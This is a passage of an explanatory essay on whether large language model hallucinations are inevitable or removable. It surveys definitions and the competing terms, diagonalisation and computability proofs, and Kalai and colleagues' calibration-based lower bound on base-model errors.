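# Are hallucinations in large language models inevitable, useful on the way to reliable AI, or removable by better training?

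## What a hallucination is, and what "inevitable" and "removable" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Such models power chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which people use to look up facts, summarise documents and write software. Much of their output is correct, but some is invented and written in the same fluent, assured prose. Researchers and journalists call this invented output hallucination. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* describes a lawyer who used ChatGPT in 2023 while writing a legal brief and got citations to nonexistent court cases.

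Researchers disagree about whether hallucinations can be eliminated. Some think false statements follow from what a language model is, so no engineering will remove them. Others trace them to particular choices in training and scoring, which developers could change. Still others think these errors drive the progress that makes later systems reliable. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it is also partly about words, because "hallucination" covers different errors in different papers and "inevitable" has at least five meanings.

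### How a model comes to give an answer

Training starts with a very large body of text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (DEEPSEEK can become D, EEP, SEE and K). The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. In symbols, pretraining lowers the average of −log p̂(x), where p̂(x) is the probability that the model assigns to a training text x. A low average means that the model closely matches the text that people write. No statement in the data is labelled "true" or "false", as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so truth affects the match only to the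 extent that people write true things.

A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would, instead of answering it. Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a human rater or another program scores them, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe the goal as turning an autocomplete model into one that does not output confident falsehoods, except where they are appropriate, as when a user asks for fiction.

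A trained model's parameters stay fixed when it answers a question. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one of the likelier tokens partly at random, appends it to the text, and runs the model again until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Because of this randomness, the same question can get different answers. No step in this loop checks the text against the facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, requesting a date only if the model knew it, and received three different dates. All three were wrong, and none was in the right season.

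Retrieval means giving the model documents or search results to answer from. These become part of the text that the model continues, so they make a correct continuation more likely but don't guarantee it. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucination, but add that it may not help with mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a word.

Abstention means declining to answer, or answering "I don't know". A model generates an abstention as a string of tokens, like any other answer, and training can make it more or less probable. For questions with a single right answer, OpenAI sorts responses into correct answers, errors and abstentions. If their shares of all questions are c, e and a, then c + e + a = 1 and accuracy is c. A "hallucination rate" may be e, or it may be e/(c + e), the share of wrong answers among the answers given. A model that answers 40 questions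 out of 100 and gets 10 of them wrong has a rate of 10% by the first measure and 25% by the second.

Calibration is the agreement between probabilities and how often things turn out true. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses the standard example of weather forecasting. When a calibrated forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. The strict version of calibration, which Kalai and colleagues take from a 1982 paper by the statistician A. P. Dawid, requires this match at every level of probability. A weaker version requires only that the average forecast equal the average frequency of rain.

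A model can be calibrated without knowing the answer. A forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day. Similarly, a language model with no information about a person's birthday is perfectly calibrated if it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. If the software then draws one of those dates at random, it will be wrong 364 times in 365, and the reader will see the date without the probability attached to it.

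### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible statement, presented as fact, that is false or has no support in the training text or in any documents the model receives with the question. This excludes gibberish, which Kalai and colleagues also set aside because current models rarely produce it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the papers on text models that had "hallucination" in the title and appeared at five major venues from 2021 to 2025, and found that only 35% defined the word as a confident or plausible error.

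The "or" in the definition joins two failures that can occur separately. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, distinguishes factuality, which is correctness about the world, from faithfulness, which is adherence to the input. In his example of unfaithfulness, an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary states that the agency rejected it. This summary is both unfaithful and false. A summary can also be unfaithful but factual, if it adds a true fact that the article never mentions, or faithful but false, if it repeats a mistake in the article.

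The usual technical labels do not settle such cases, because "extrinsic" is used in two ways. "Intrinsic" hallucinations contradict the supplied text. In the early surveys that Kim and colleagues review, "extrinsic" hallucinations add information that nobody can verify from that text. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for hallucinations that contradict the training data or external reality. A true but unsupported addition is therefore extrinsic in the older usage but need not be an error in the newer one. It is safer to say each time whether "hallucination" means false about the world or unsupported by the document.

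Sometimes the two standards conflict. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is then asked where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address, which is correct about the real world but wrong according to the passage. The paper proposes to treat all hallucination as inaccurate world modelling that shows in the output. This definition helps only once someone has specified whether the question is about the world in the passage or the real one.

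"Support" has to include what follows from the sources by sound reasoning. If it meant only presence in the training data, every new theorem would be a hallucination. Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, a philosophical paper on generative models in science, makes this objection to a definition that flags any output far from the training data. A filter built on that definition would throw out discoveries along with errors.

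Fabrication is the narrower case in which the model invents a specific item, such as a citation, a quotation, a date or a software package. A model that repeats a common myth is instead reproducing its training text, where the myth may appear thousands of times. Rathkopf would not call this hallucination, because his definition requires the error to come from the model's own generative activity and not be inherited from the training data or the input. He also requires that the error be unintended, which excludes the deliberate simplifications of scientific models. The broader definition here includes myths, since a user who receives a false statement as fact is misled either way. But the two kinds of error need different remedies, because cleaner data removes myths but does not by itself supply a missing fact, such as a person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training has already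 reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Hallucination differs from both lying and fiction. On the traditional philosophical account, a liar asserts what he believes to be false in order to make somebody else believe it. Whether a model has hallucinated depends on its output and how that output relates to the facts, so we can identify a hallucination without deciding whether the model has beliefs or intentions. Fiction is not hallucination because it does not present its inventions as fact. A made-up court case is acceptable in a short story but is a fabrication in a legal brief. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, distinguishes creativity from hallucination on similar grounds, because creative output need not violate accuracy.

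### Three awkward cases

If a model has no information about a birthday, outputs "10 September", and happens to be right, the statement is true but still a hallucination by the second half of the definition, because nothing in the sources supports it. A grader with an answer key would mark it correct, and Kim and colleagues also classify a correct answer to the original question as no hallucination. Measured hallucination rates therefore miss lucky guesses, which makes a model that guesses freely look better informed than it is. This effect is tiny for birthdays but large for questions with two possible answers.

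If a model answers "I am not sure, but it may be 10 September" and the date is wrong, this is not a hallucination, because the model did not present the date as fact. Kim and colleagues class hedged guesses like this one with plain abstentions as expressed uncertainty, because the reader is warned to check. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept separate, though only 4 had done so in their own work. The paper's proposed labelling scheme applies this distinction less cleanly, since it labels questions rather than single answers. If a model never gets a question right under any wording, expressing doubt under just one wording is enough for the question to count as uncertainty, even if the model answered the original wording with a confident falsehood.

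A hedge also applies only to the claim it is attached to. The answer "I am not sure of the day, but she was born in Vienna" expresses doubt about the date but still states the birthplace as fact.

The third case is a real paper cited for something it does not contain. The model has not fabricated the citation, but its claim that the paper reports the finding is false, and that makes it a hallucination even if the finding itself is true. If the model adds a quotation that appears nowhere in the paper, the quotation is a fabrication as well. These errors are harder to catch than invented titles, which a search of a library catalogue exposes, because somebody has to read the paper to find them.

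For long answers, the error rate also depends on the unit of counting. Kalai and colleagues count a response with one or more falsehoods as an error, but concede that degrees of error would be natural for something like a biography. If one sentence in a fifty-sentence biography is false, the failure rate is 100% per response and 2% per sentence.

### The dispute over the word

Several authors reject the term "hallucination", and the choice of name matters here because each candidate implies a cause. Human hallucination is a failure of perception, and if language models' errors had the same cause, better input would fix them. An opinion piece in Scientific American uses the example of Macbeth, who sees a dagger that isn't there. Something has gone wrong with his perception, which normally connects him with the world, whereas a language model has no such connection to begin with.

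The article proposes the term "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech without concern for whether it is true. An earlier paper by the same writers made the case in an academic journal in 2024. On this account, true and false outputs come from one process, so a model produces bullshit even when it is right, which resolves the puzzle of the lucky guess. The article also raises the concern that talk of hallucinating machines shifts blame away from the people who build and use them. The account is a fair description of pretraining, since the training objective refers to text and not to truth. It fits post-training less well, because developers reward correct answers at that stage, however imperfectly, so the process is not wholly indifferent to correctness.

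"Confabulation" comes from clinical neurology, where it means the false stories that some patients with brain damage produce to fill gaps in memory, with no intent to deceive. The word suggests that the model lacks knowledge, which retrieval or more training could supply. But researchers define it in conflicting ways. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* defines confabulations as answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Kim and colleagues call an error a confabulation if no rewording, instruction or sampling setting ever produces the right answer. If some rewording does, they call it a semantic illusion, named after the mistake people make when they answer "two" to the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, despite knowing it was Noah. A model that gives the same wrong answer however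 it is prompted or sampled is therefore confabulating by Kim and colleagues' definition but not by the first.

The distinction behind that second test is useful, whatever one calls it, because it separates errors that rewording may fix from errors that need new information. However, trying more rewordings can change an error's label from gap to illusion, but never the reverse, so the count of gaps is an upper limit. In the paper's trials, the labels settled after about ten rewordings.

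Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’*, prefers to call a hallucination a prediction error and suggests names such as "data-driven fabrication". He partly blames a design that always produces an answer and has no inherent way of saying "I don't know". That is wrong as a general claim about language models, since in one test that OpenAI reports, a model gave no specific answer to 52% of the questions. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, go furthest and argue that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit even metaphorically, because the human mind is the wrong comparison. They may be right about the metaphor. But Rathkopf, who also finds the word misleading, suspects that insisting on a replacement would be futile, and a stated definition achieves most of what a better name would.

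### Five senses of "inevitable"

Two trivial models are counterexamples to the strongest claim of inevitability, that every language model must state falsehoods. One answers "I don't know" to everything. The other, described by Kalai and colleagues, combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and compute 3 + 8, and it answers "I don't know" to anything it can't look up or calculate. It never hallucinates as long as its entries are true and stay true.

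Neither model is much use. The always-abstaining model has e = 0 because a = 1, and the lookup table is correct only on the questions its builders foresaw. A substantive inevitability claim must therefore include a requirement of usefulness that these two models don't meet. At least five such claims have been made, and they add different requirements.

The weakest sense of "inevitable" is that every model is wrong on some input. Proofs from the theory of computation establish a claim of this form, using a definition that, in Cossio's summary, allows exactly one correct output for each input. This definition requires a model to answer every question. "I don't know" counts as a failure unless it is the correct output, so a model that asserts nothing fails on almost every input. Such a proof also doesn't show how often a model will be wrong in use, because the input in question might be one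 that no person will ever type.

A stronger claim is that any model that answers a useful portion of the questions people actually ask will always get some of them wrong. This is the claim most users want to know about. Whether it is true depends on who is asking and what they ask, so it mostly has to be settled by measurement.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes a base model towards calibration, and that a calibrated base model must produce errors at a rate tied to how many facts in its training text follow no learnable pattern. This argument adds the requirement that the model fit the text statistically. They state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, since post-training may move a model away from calibration and towards abstention.

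A fourth claim is that a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work that reaches this conclusion for broad classes of languages. Rathkopf makes a related argument about models that generate protein structures or weather maps. There are 10<sup>130</sup> possible amino-acid sequences of length 100, no training set can settle what is true of all of them, and some of the model's predictions will be wrong where the training data leaves the answer open.

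The last claim is that hallucination will persist as long as developers tune models for tests that give no credit for abstaining. This is a forecast about how people in the industry will behave, and a change in the tests could make it false without any advance in learning theory.

"Removable" also has several meanings. It can mean that a model never hallucinates on any input, or that it does so too rarely to matter on the inputs people send. It can also mean that e/(c + e), the share of wrong answers among answers given, stays below a chosen limit while the model abstains on the remaining questions. This third standard needs a minimum for c + e, the share of questions the model answers, because otherwise a model could meet it by always abstaining.

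| If this claim is true | Never wrong | Negligibly often wrong | Below a chosen rate, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some input gets a wrong answer | Impossible, if abstaining counts as wrong | Possible | Possible |
| Some questions that people ask get wrong answers | Impossible for a useful model | Depends on the size of the rate | Possible |
| Pretraining forces errors on base models | Impossible for a calibrated base model | Impossible for that model if its text holds many patternless facts | Possible after post-training |
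| Wide coverage forces errors | Impossible at that breadth | Depends on the breadth | Possible, at some cost in breadth |
| Present incentives preserve errors | Unlikely until incentives change | Unlikely until incentives change | Possible, but poorly rewarded |

Some claims that seem to contradict each other are about different models. OpenAI denies that hallucinations are inevitable, arguing that models can abstain when uncertain. Rathkopf holds that no refinement of the architecture will produce a generative model free of them. OpenAI's point refutes the claim that every language model must state falsehoods, but Rathkopf is talking about models meant to produce detailed new structures, which they couldn't do if they constantly abstained.

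Rathkopf and Kim and colleagues still differ over errors that carry a warning. For Rathkopf, a misrepresentation remains a hallucination after someone has recognised it as one, much as an optical illusion remains an illusion to a person who knows the trick. Kim and colleagues do not count a wrong answer that comes with an expression of doubt. Rathkopf's argument from the size of the space shows that a model must lack knowledge somewhere, but not that it must present its guess there as fact, which is what produces a hallucination on the definition adopted above. Whether a model can avoid doing so depends on how well it can separate what it has learned from what it has not, which is easiest when it knows either nothing or nearly everything about a subject. In OpenAI's example of a question in Māori, a small model that knows none of the language can simply abstain, whereas a model that knows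 some has to work out how far to trust its answer.

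## The proofs that every model must be wrong somewhere

The weakest of the five senses of "inevitable" is that every model is wrong on some input, and this claim rests on a mathematical proof. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) gave a version of the proof that several later papers dispute or extend. They conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination from real language models, whatever the architecture, training method or prompt, but the theorem they prove is narrower.

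### The diagonal argument

The proof has four premises:

1. A trained language model is a computable function. For every input text, it produces an output text after finitely many steps.
2. The truth is also a computable function, f, which assigns exactly one correct output to every input.
3. The model learns about f only from examples, each of which pairs an input with its correct output. It may see any finite number of them.
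4. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f on at least one input.

Xu and colleagues prove that, for any training procedure, there is some f for which the procedure never produces a model that agrees with f on every input. Their proof uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor devised to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. A small example with three models, three questions and numerical answers shows how it works.

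| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 2 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 5 | **1** | 10 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 2 | **9** |
| Constructed truth | 5 | 2 | 10 |

The bold numbers on the diagonal are model 1's answer to question 1, model 2's answer to question 2 and model 3's answer to question 3. Adding one to each gives the true answers in the bottom row, so every model is wrong on the question that shares its number. The construction guarantees only that each model makes at least one error, and in this table each model gets the other two questions right. A fourth model that answered 5, 2 and 10 would get all three questions right, but we could then add a fourth question and choose a true answer that differs from model 4's.

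In the full proof, the list is infinite. It contains every model in some set at every stage of training: untrained, trained on one example, trained on two, and so on. Each entry can have its own question because there are infinitely many possible input texts. If a program can generate the list, the set is called computably enumerable. The truth then stays computable, because another program can find the correct answer to question i by running entry i and changing its answer. Xu and colleagues point out that all existing models belong to such a set because they run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

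So for any computably enumerable set of models, there is a computable truth on which every model in the set errs at every stage of training. A variation of the proof makes every model err infinitely often. The correct answer to question i must differ from the answers of models 1 through i, so in the table the truth could be 5, 3 and 11. Model 1 is then wrong on every question, model 2 is wrong on every question from question 2 on, and so on.

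The theorem for a single model follows if the list contains only that model and its training stages. It covers every computable model, but the truth that one model gets wrong may differ from the truth that another gets wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that there is a single truth that every computable model gets wrong on infinitely many inputs. That truth cannot be computable, because a program that computed it would be a model that made no errors.

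Xu and colleagues formally count "I don't know" as an error, but they accept in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They limit their practical conclusion to "useful" models, which may refuse any number of questions but eventually answer one from outside their training data. That answer is wrong in some possible world. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of hallucination, but it is a much weaker claim, because the same is true of any answer.

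### From a possible truth to the actual one

For a model that has finished training, we don't need the diagonal argument to find a truth it gets wrong. We can take any function that differs from the model's output on one input and call it the truth. We could do the same with a pocket calculator, because some computable function assigns 12 to "5 + 6", but nobody would call the disagreement a defect in the calculator. We could also list all of a human expert's answers, change one, and call the result a truth that she fails to match. If this were enough to show that language models inevitably hallucinate, it would show the same of experts and calculators.

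The diagonal argument also shows that no fixed training procedure can master every computable truth, even with unlimited correct examples. This limit affects users only if the facts they ask about resemble the truth constructed in the proof, and there is little reason to think they do. The proof constructs that truth from the models' own outputs. Xu and colleagues apply the construction to orderings, such as the chronological order of events. If the trained model answers that item A comes before item B, the construction puts B before A. The order of real events does not depend on a model's outputs.

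Xu and colleagues try to close this gap by arguing that their formal world is part of the real one. Cossio likewise extends the theorem to practice, reasoning that real models are a subset of computable models. This shows that the theorem covers real models, but not that the actual truth is one they must get wrong somewhere. Xu and colleagues also prove that if the possible truths form a computably enumerable set, some model can learn any of them without error from finitely many examples. It can go down the list of candidate truths and adopt the first that fits every example so far. Whether error-free learning is possible in principle therefore depends on how wide a range of truths the model must be able to learn.

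The assumption that each question has a single correct output is also doubtful. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects that different sentences can express the same meaning, and that "I don't know" should not simply count as wrong. Suzuki and colleagues partly address this by giving each question a set of acceptable answers. But to prove that every model errs, they construct a ground truth with only one acceptable answer per question. If "I don't know" were always acceptable, their negative theorem would be false, because a model that always gave that answer would never err.

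Xu and colleagues exempt from their proof models that receive information about the truth from sources other than training examples, such as search engines and databases. The exemption can't apply to every tool, since a model with a fixed database attached is just another computable function. It makes sense where the tool supplies new information when the user asks.

Xu and colleagues also ran experiments, from December 2023 to May 2024, on models that are now several generations old. They asked five models to list every string of a given length made of the letters a and b. Any polynomial-time model must fail at some length, because each added letter doubles the list. Two versions of GPT-4 did best, succeeding up to length six and failing at seven. The theorem's time limit is unlikely to explain that failure, because the correct list at length seven has only 128 strings, or 896 characters,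 which is far less text than these models could handle. All five models also failed to return the fifth character of 256-character strings. The paper classes this as a task that some model can learn without error, so something other than computability was causing these mistakes.

### Arguments from Gödel and the halting problem

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) go further in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*. They claim that every stage of a model's work, from collecting training data to the final fact-check, has a non-zero probability of producing hallucinations. They draw on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and on Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will halt.

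In the Gödel-like step, a model outputs "there are true facts beyond those in my training data". If the statement is false, the model has hallucinated. If it is true, Banerjee and colleagues argue, it is still a hallucination because nothing in the training data verifies it. But anyone who knows that the training data is finite and that arithmetic has infinitely many truths can infer the statement, and sound inference counts as support. Banerjee and colleagues also give no reason why a model would have to output it.

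Banerjee and colleagues base their main step on the halting problem. In theory, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can simulate any computer program, so no general method can predict for every model and prompt whether the output will end. They infer that a model cannot determine in advance what it will generate, and that it can therefore generate anything, including falsehoods. This inference is invalid. A program that prints "I don't know" and stops is predictable, even though no single method predicts all programs. Developers can also cap the length of an answer, which guarantees that it ends.

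A better reason to think that a false output always has some probability is that language models normally assign every token a probability above zero, so software that draws at random from all tokens can produce any text. But the probability of a false output may be one in a trillion, and software that draws only from the most likely tokens cannot produce many texts at all.

The claim that fact-checking must fail has a similar weakness. Banerjee and colleagues argue that no checker can, in finitely many steps, make every output match an ideal model's, because such a checker would solve an undecidable problem about arbitrary programs. The argument doesn't rule out far easier checks, such as looking up whether a cited case appears in court records. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate their thesis with a prompt whose full answer would be infinitely long, and they treat the failures of three chatbots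 as confirmation. A model could avoid hallucinating by replying that nobody can carry out the instruction. Bowen Xu makes this point about unsolvable problems in general. Suzuki and colleagues give the example of the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets; a model can acceptably answer that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute it.

### Four properties that cannot all hold

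Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, places the conflict inside the model. He pictures an answer as the outcome of an auction. The bidders are components of the network, each of which holds partial knowledge and competes to shape the answer. Ideally, the process would have four properties:

- truthful reporting, so that components report what they know;
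- semantic information conservation, so that the answer carries no more confidence than the components supplied;
- participation of every relevant knowledge source;
- knowledge-constrained optimality, so that the answer is the best that the available knowledge supports.

Karpowicz proves that these cannot all hold when a question makes the components compete over a fact they share. The proof uses the Green–Laffont theorem from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for combining private information. When components compete this way, a scheme that elicits truthful reports and selects the best outcome cannot also balance its charges and credits. He derives similar conflicts for components that report probabilities and for a simplified transformer, where the combined answer is more confident than the separate contributions justify. Each result depends on a particular way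 of assigning credit to components, and he leaves open whether all three describe one mechanism.

His own example suggests that the conflict need not produce a falsehood. A model has information that two countries held talks and that one wanted a trade agreement, but not on how the talks ended. It could fabricate a 15% tariff cut, or it could answer that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it does not know the outcome. The second answer contains no hallucination by the definition used here, and Karpowicz calls it truthful, faulting it only because a user may find it unsatisfying.

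Karpowicz accepts much of this. He says his theorem does not prove that every model must fail, that every question must lead to a failure, or that the output must be false, since a model can be overconfident in a correct answer. He also proves that, under certain conditions, a program can check whether an answer claims only what a given body of evidence entails. An answer that passes this check may still be false, because the evidence may be wrong.

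### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki and colleagues accept that every model may err on infinitely many inputs, but they ask how likely a model is to err on the inputs it receives. Let S be an input drawn at random from a distribution μ, h(S) the model's answer and F₀(S) the set of acceptable answers. The hallucination probability is the chance that the answer is not in the acceptable set, Pr(h(S) ∉ F₀(S)).

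Infinitely many errors can have a very small total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right on the first twenty questions and wrong on all the others makes infinitely many errors, yet it gets fewer than one query in a million wrong.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that some training procedure can push the hallucination probability below any chosen level, for every truth and every distribution of inputs. The guarantee holds with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, and it has these conditions:

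- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions that the model will later receive.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable. They note that the result essentially survives if only the most frequent answer to each question is acceptable.
- There is enough training data. To know in advance how much is enough, one also needs a bound on how often long inputs occur.

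The procedure in the proof memorises every training question with its answer and returns an empty text for any question it has not seen. With enough data, it will have seen nearly everything that users ask, but the amount required grows exponentially with the length of the inputs. There are more than 10<sup>28</sup> strings of 20 characters made from 26 letters and a space. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no procedure can avoid this growth without assumptions about the structure of language. If a procedure has too little data, there is always some possible set of correct answers and some distribution of questions for which its expected error rate is at least one half. They add that real models may need far less data because language has regularities, but they do not calculate how much less.

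Bowen Xu objects that real inputs have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many and a training set could in theory contain them all. This undercuts the claim of infinitely many errors, but the objection has a similar limit, because nobody could collect such a training set.

The theorem therefore rebuts the claim that a model could always be right, but it doesn't show how to build a reliable one. The diagonal argument applies equally to a model that errs on half of all queries and one that errs on one in a billion, so it cannot explain why a particular model errs as often as it does. The explanation has to lie in the data or the algorithm, including the limits on computing time.

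Whether a tiny probability of error is acceptable depends on the use. Suzuki and colleagues compare it to the negligible risk of losing information that engineers tolerate in data compression. But at an error rate of one in a million, a service that handles a billion queries a day would still make a thousand errors a day, and some might concern drug doses.

### The open world

Bowen Xu rejects the condition that future questions come from the same distribution as the training questions, which he calls the closed-world assumption. He argues that intelligent systems face an open world, where time, space and the range of tasks have no bounds and the future need not match the past. He cites David Hume's argument that no amount of past experience makes a prediction infallible, and Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day, expects this to continue, and is then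 slaughtered. A related result in machine learning, the "no free lunch" theorem, shows that nobody can claim one learned rule is better than another without some assumption about future cases.

He distinguishes errors by their cause. A model that names Chang'an as the capital of China has outdated knowledge. He does not count this as hallucination, though the broader definition used here does. A model that contradicts a fact in its training data has memorised that fact wrongly, and developers can in principle correct this because the training data is finite. The third kind of error occurs when a model generalises wrongly to a case outside its training data, and he considers this inevitable for people as well as machines.

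He also does not accept abstention as a full remedy. A model that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2, and if it answered only from memory, it would be little more than a database. A second model trained to detect errors would not solve the problem either, because it too would have to judge cases it had never seen.

This is a philosophical argument rather than a proof about language models. It makes a good case that any system that goes beyond its evidence will sometimes be wrong. But a system can be wrong without presenting its error as fact, as when a forecaster gives a 99% chance to something that doesn't happen. The multiplication example shows that some steps beyond the training data are safe, because the answer follows logically. A careful model could take those steps, hedge its forecasts and abstain on birthdays it has never seen. But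 the objection to error detectors applies here too. Deciding when to hedge is itself a judgement about new cases, so a model that answers enough to be useful in an open world will probably sometimes be both confident and wrong, though the argument doesn't show how often.

### Which kind of inevitability follows

Xu and colleagues' theorem supports only the weakest sense of "inevitable", and only in the form that every model errs on some possible truth. Banerjee and colleagues show at most that no universal method can rule errors out. Karpowicz's result fits none of the five senses exactly, because it concerns excess confidence and not falsehood. Bowen Xu's argument comes closest to the claim that matters most to users, that a useful model will always get some of their questions wrong, but it rests on a view of what the world is like. None of these arguments rules out a negligible error rate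 on questions that resemble ample, accurate training data. Proving a minimum error rate requires a premise about the training text, such as the share of facts that appear in it only once.

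## Why learning from text produces false facts

The premise about facts that appear only once comes from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). Its example is a sentence reporting that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. People write many such sentences, so a phone keyboard that suggests words should offer "sandwich" after "tuna". But if the keyboard's software wrote whole reports like this, nearly all of them would be false, because far more such reports are possible than are true. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text well, and a model can do that and still be a bad source of facts.

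Kalai and Vempala derived a minimum rate at which such a predictor hallucinates. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the result to cover questions and abstentions, and derived it from a more general link between generating text and classifying it. Their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026), grew out of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Both versions of the result assume that the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains errors, so the authors expect real base models to do worse.

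### A language model as a classifier

Let X be a set of plausible texts (no gibberish), split into valid texts, V, and errors, E. For one person's birthday, V contains the true date and E contains the 364 wrong ones. The training text comes from a distribution p, where p(x) is the probability of drawing text x. The training text has no errors, so p(E) = 0. The base model is another distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err = p̂(E), is the probability that it generates an error.

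Now imagine a test in which a classifier has to tell valid texts from errors. Half of the test items come from p, and the other half are random members of E, each equally likely. Any language model can take this test without further training. It labels a text valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise labels it an error. The share of items it labels wrongly is err<sub>iiv</sub>, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Theorem 1 of the Nature paper relates the two error rates:

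err ≥ 2 · err<sub>iiv</sub> − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model generates the texts it labels valid and how often those texts occur in the training distribution. If T is the set of these texts, then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts an error, the model must have given that error a probability above 1/|E|. The test presents the same error with probability 1/(2|E|), so the model generates it more than twice as often as the test presents it.

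The other mistake is to reject valid texts. If the rejected valid texts make up a share q of the training distribution, they make up q/2 of the test. The model has to generate texts below the threshold about as often as they occur in training, so these texts make up at least q − δ of its output. Little of that output can be valid, because there are only |V| valid texts and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Errors therefore make up at least q − δ − |V|/|E| of the model's output. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

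For example, a model with no information about one person's birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err<sub>iiv</sub> = 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ = 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

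A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and the theorem allows for this. If the training text always states the date, it never contains this model's answer, so δ = 1 and the lower bound falls below zero. On unlearnable facts, a model can avoid errors only if δ is large.

### Why pretraining keeps the calibration term small

Suppose a model gives 70% of its probability to the texts in T, but these make up only 60% of the training distribution. Pretraining minimises the average of −log p̂(x), and the model could lower this average by multiplying the probabilities of all the texts in T by a number slightly below 1, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that, as this adjustment begins, the average changes at a rate exactly δ in size. If δ is not zero, training has not reached a minimum. Any model flexible enough to make this adjustment should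 therefore finish pretraining with a small δ.

The argument concerns the average loss over the whole distribution of text, whereas training lowers the average loss on a finite sample. The two averages can differ if a model memorises its sample. A model that only recites training documents never errs, but it gives new documents zero probability and so fails as a predictor.

A small δ is also a weak form of calibration, because it compares totals at a single threshold. The usual evidence that base models are calibrated comes from OpenAI's GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala caution that choosing among four options differs from generating facts freely. Their definition of calibration applies to whole pieces of information, however a model words them, and they concede that computing it is infeasible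 for many models. The claim that δ is small in large base models therefore rests mainly on the rescaling argument.

### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 gives a number only with an estimate of err<sub>iiv</sub>. Kalai and colleagues estimate it for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. In their model, the correct answer to each question is chosen at random from a list of possible answers, independently of every other question. Knowing a million people's birthdays therefore doesn't help you predict the next person's.

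If a fact is missing from the training data, training didn't depend on it, so we can treat the right answer as if it were picked at random after training ended. On average, the model can do no better than a coin toss at telling that answer from a random wrong one, whatever probabilities it has assigned. Unlike the diagonal argument, this one doesn't rely on choosing the true answers to contradict the model.

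The next step is to estimate how often a question concerns a fact missing from the training data. Developers can't count facts they have never seen, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often they will come up, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If you set aside one of N examples at random, its fact will be missing from the others exactly when it is a singleton, a fact that appears only once in the full sample. The chance of this equals the share of examples that are singletons, and the next example from the same source should contain a new fact about as often.

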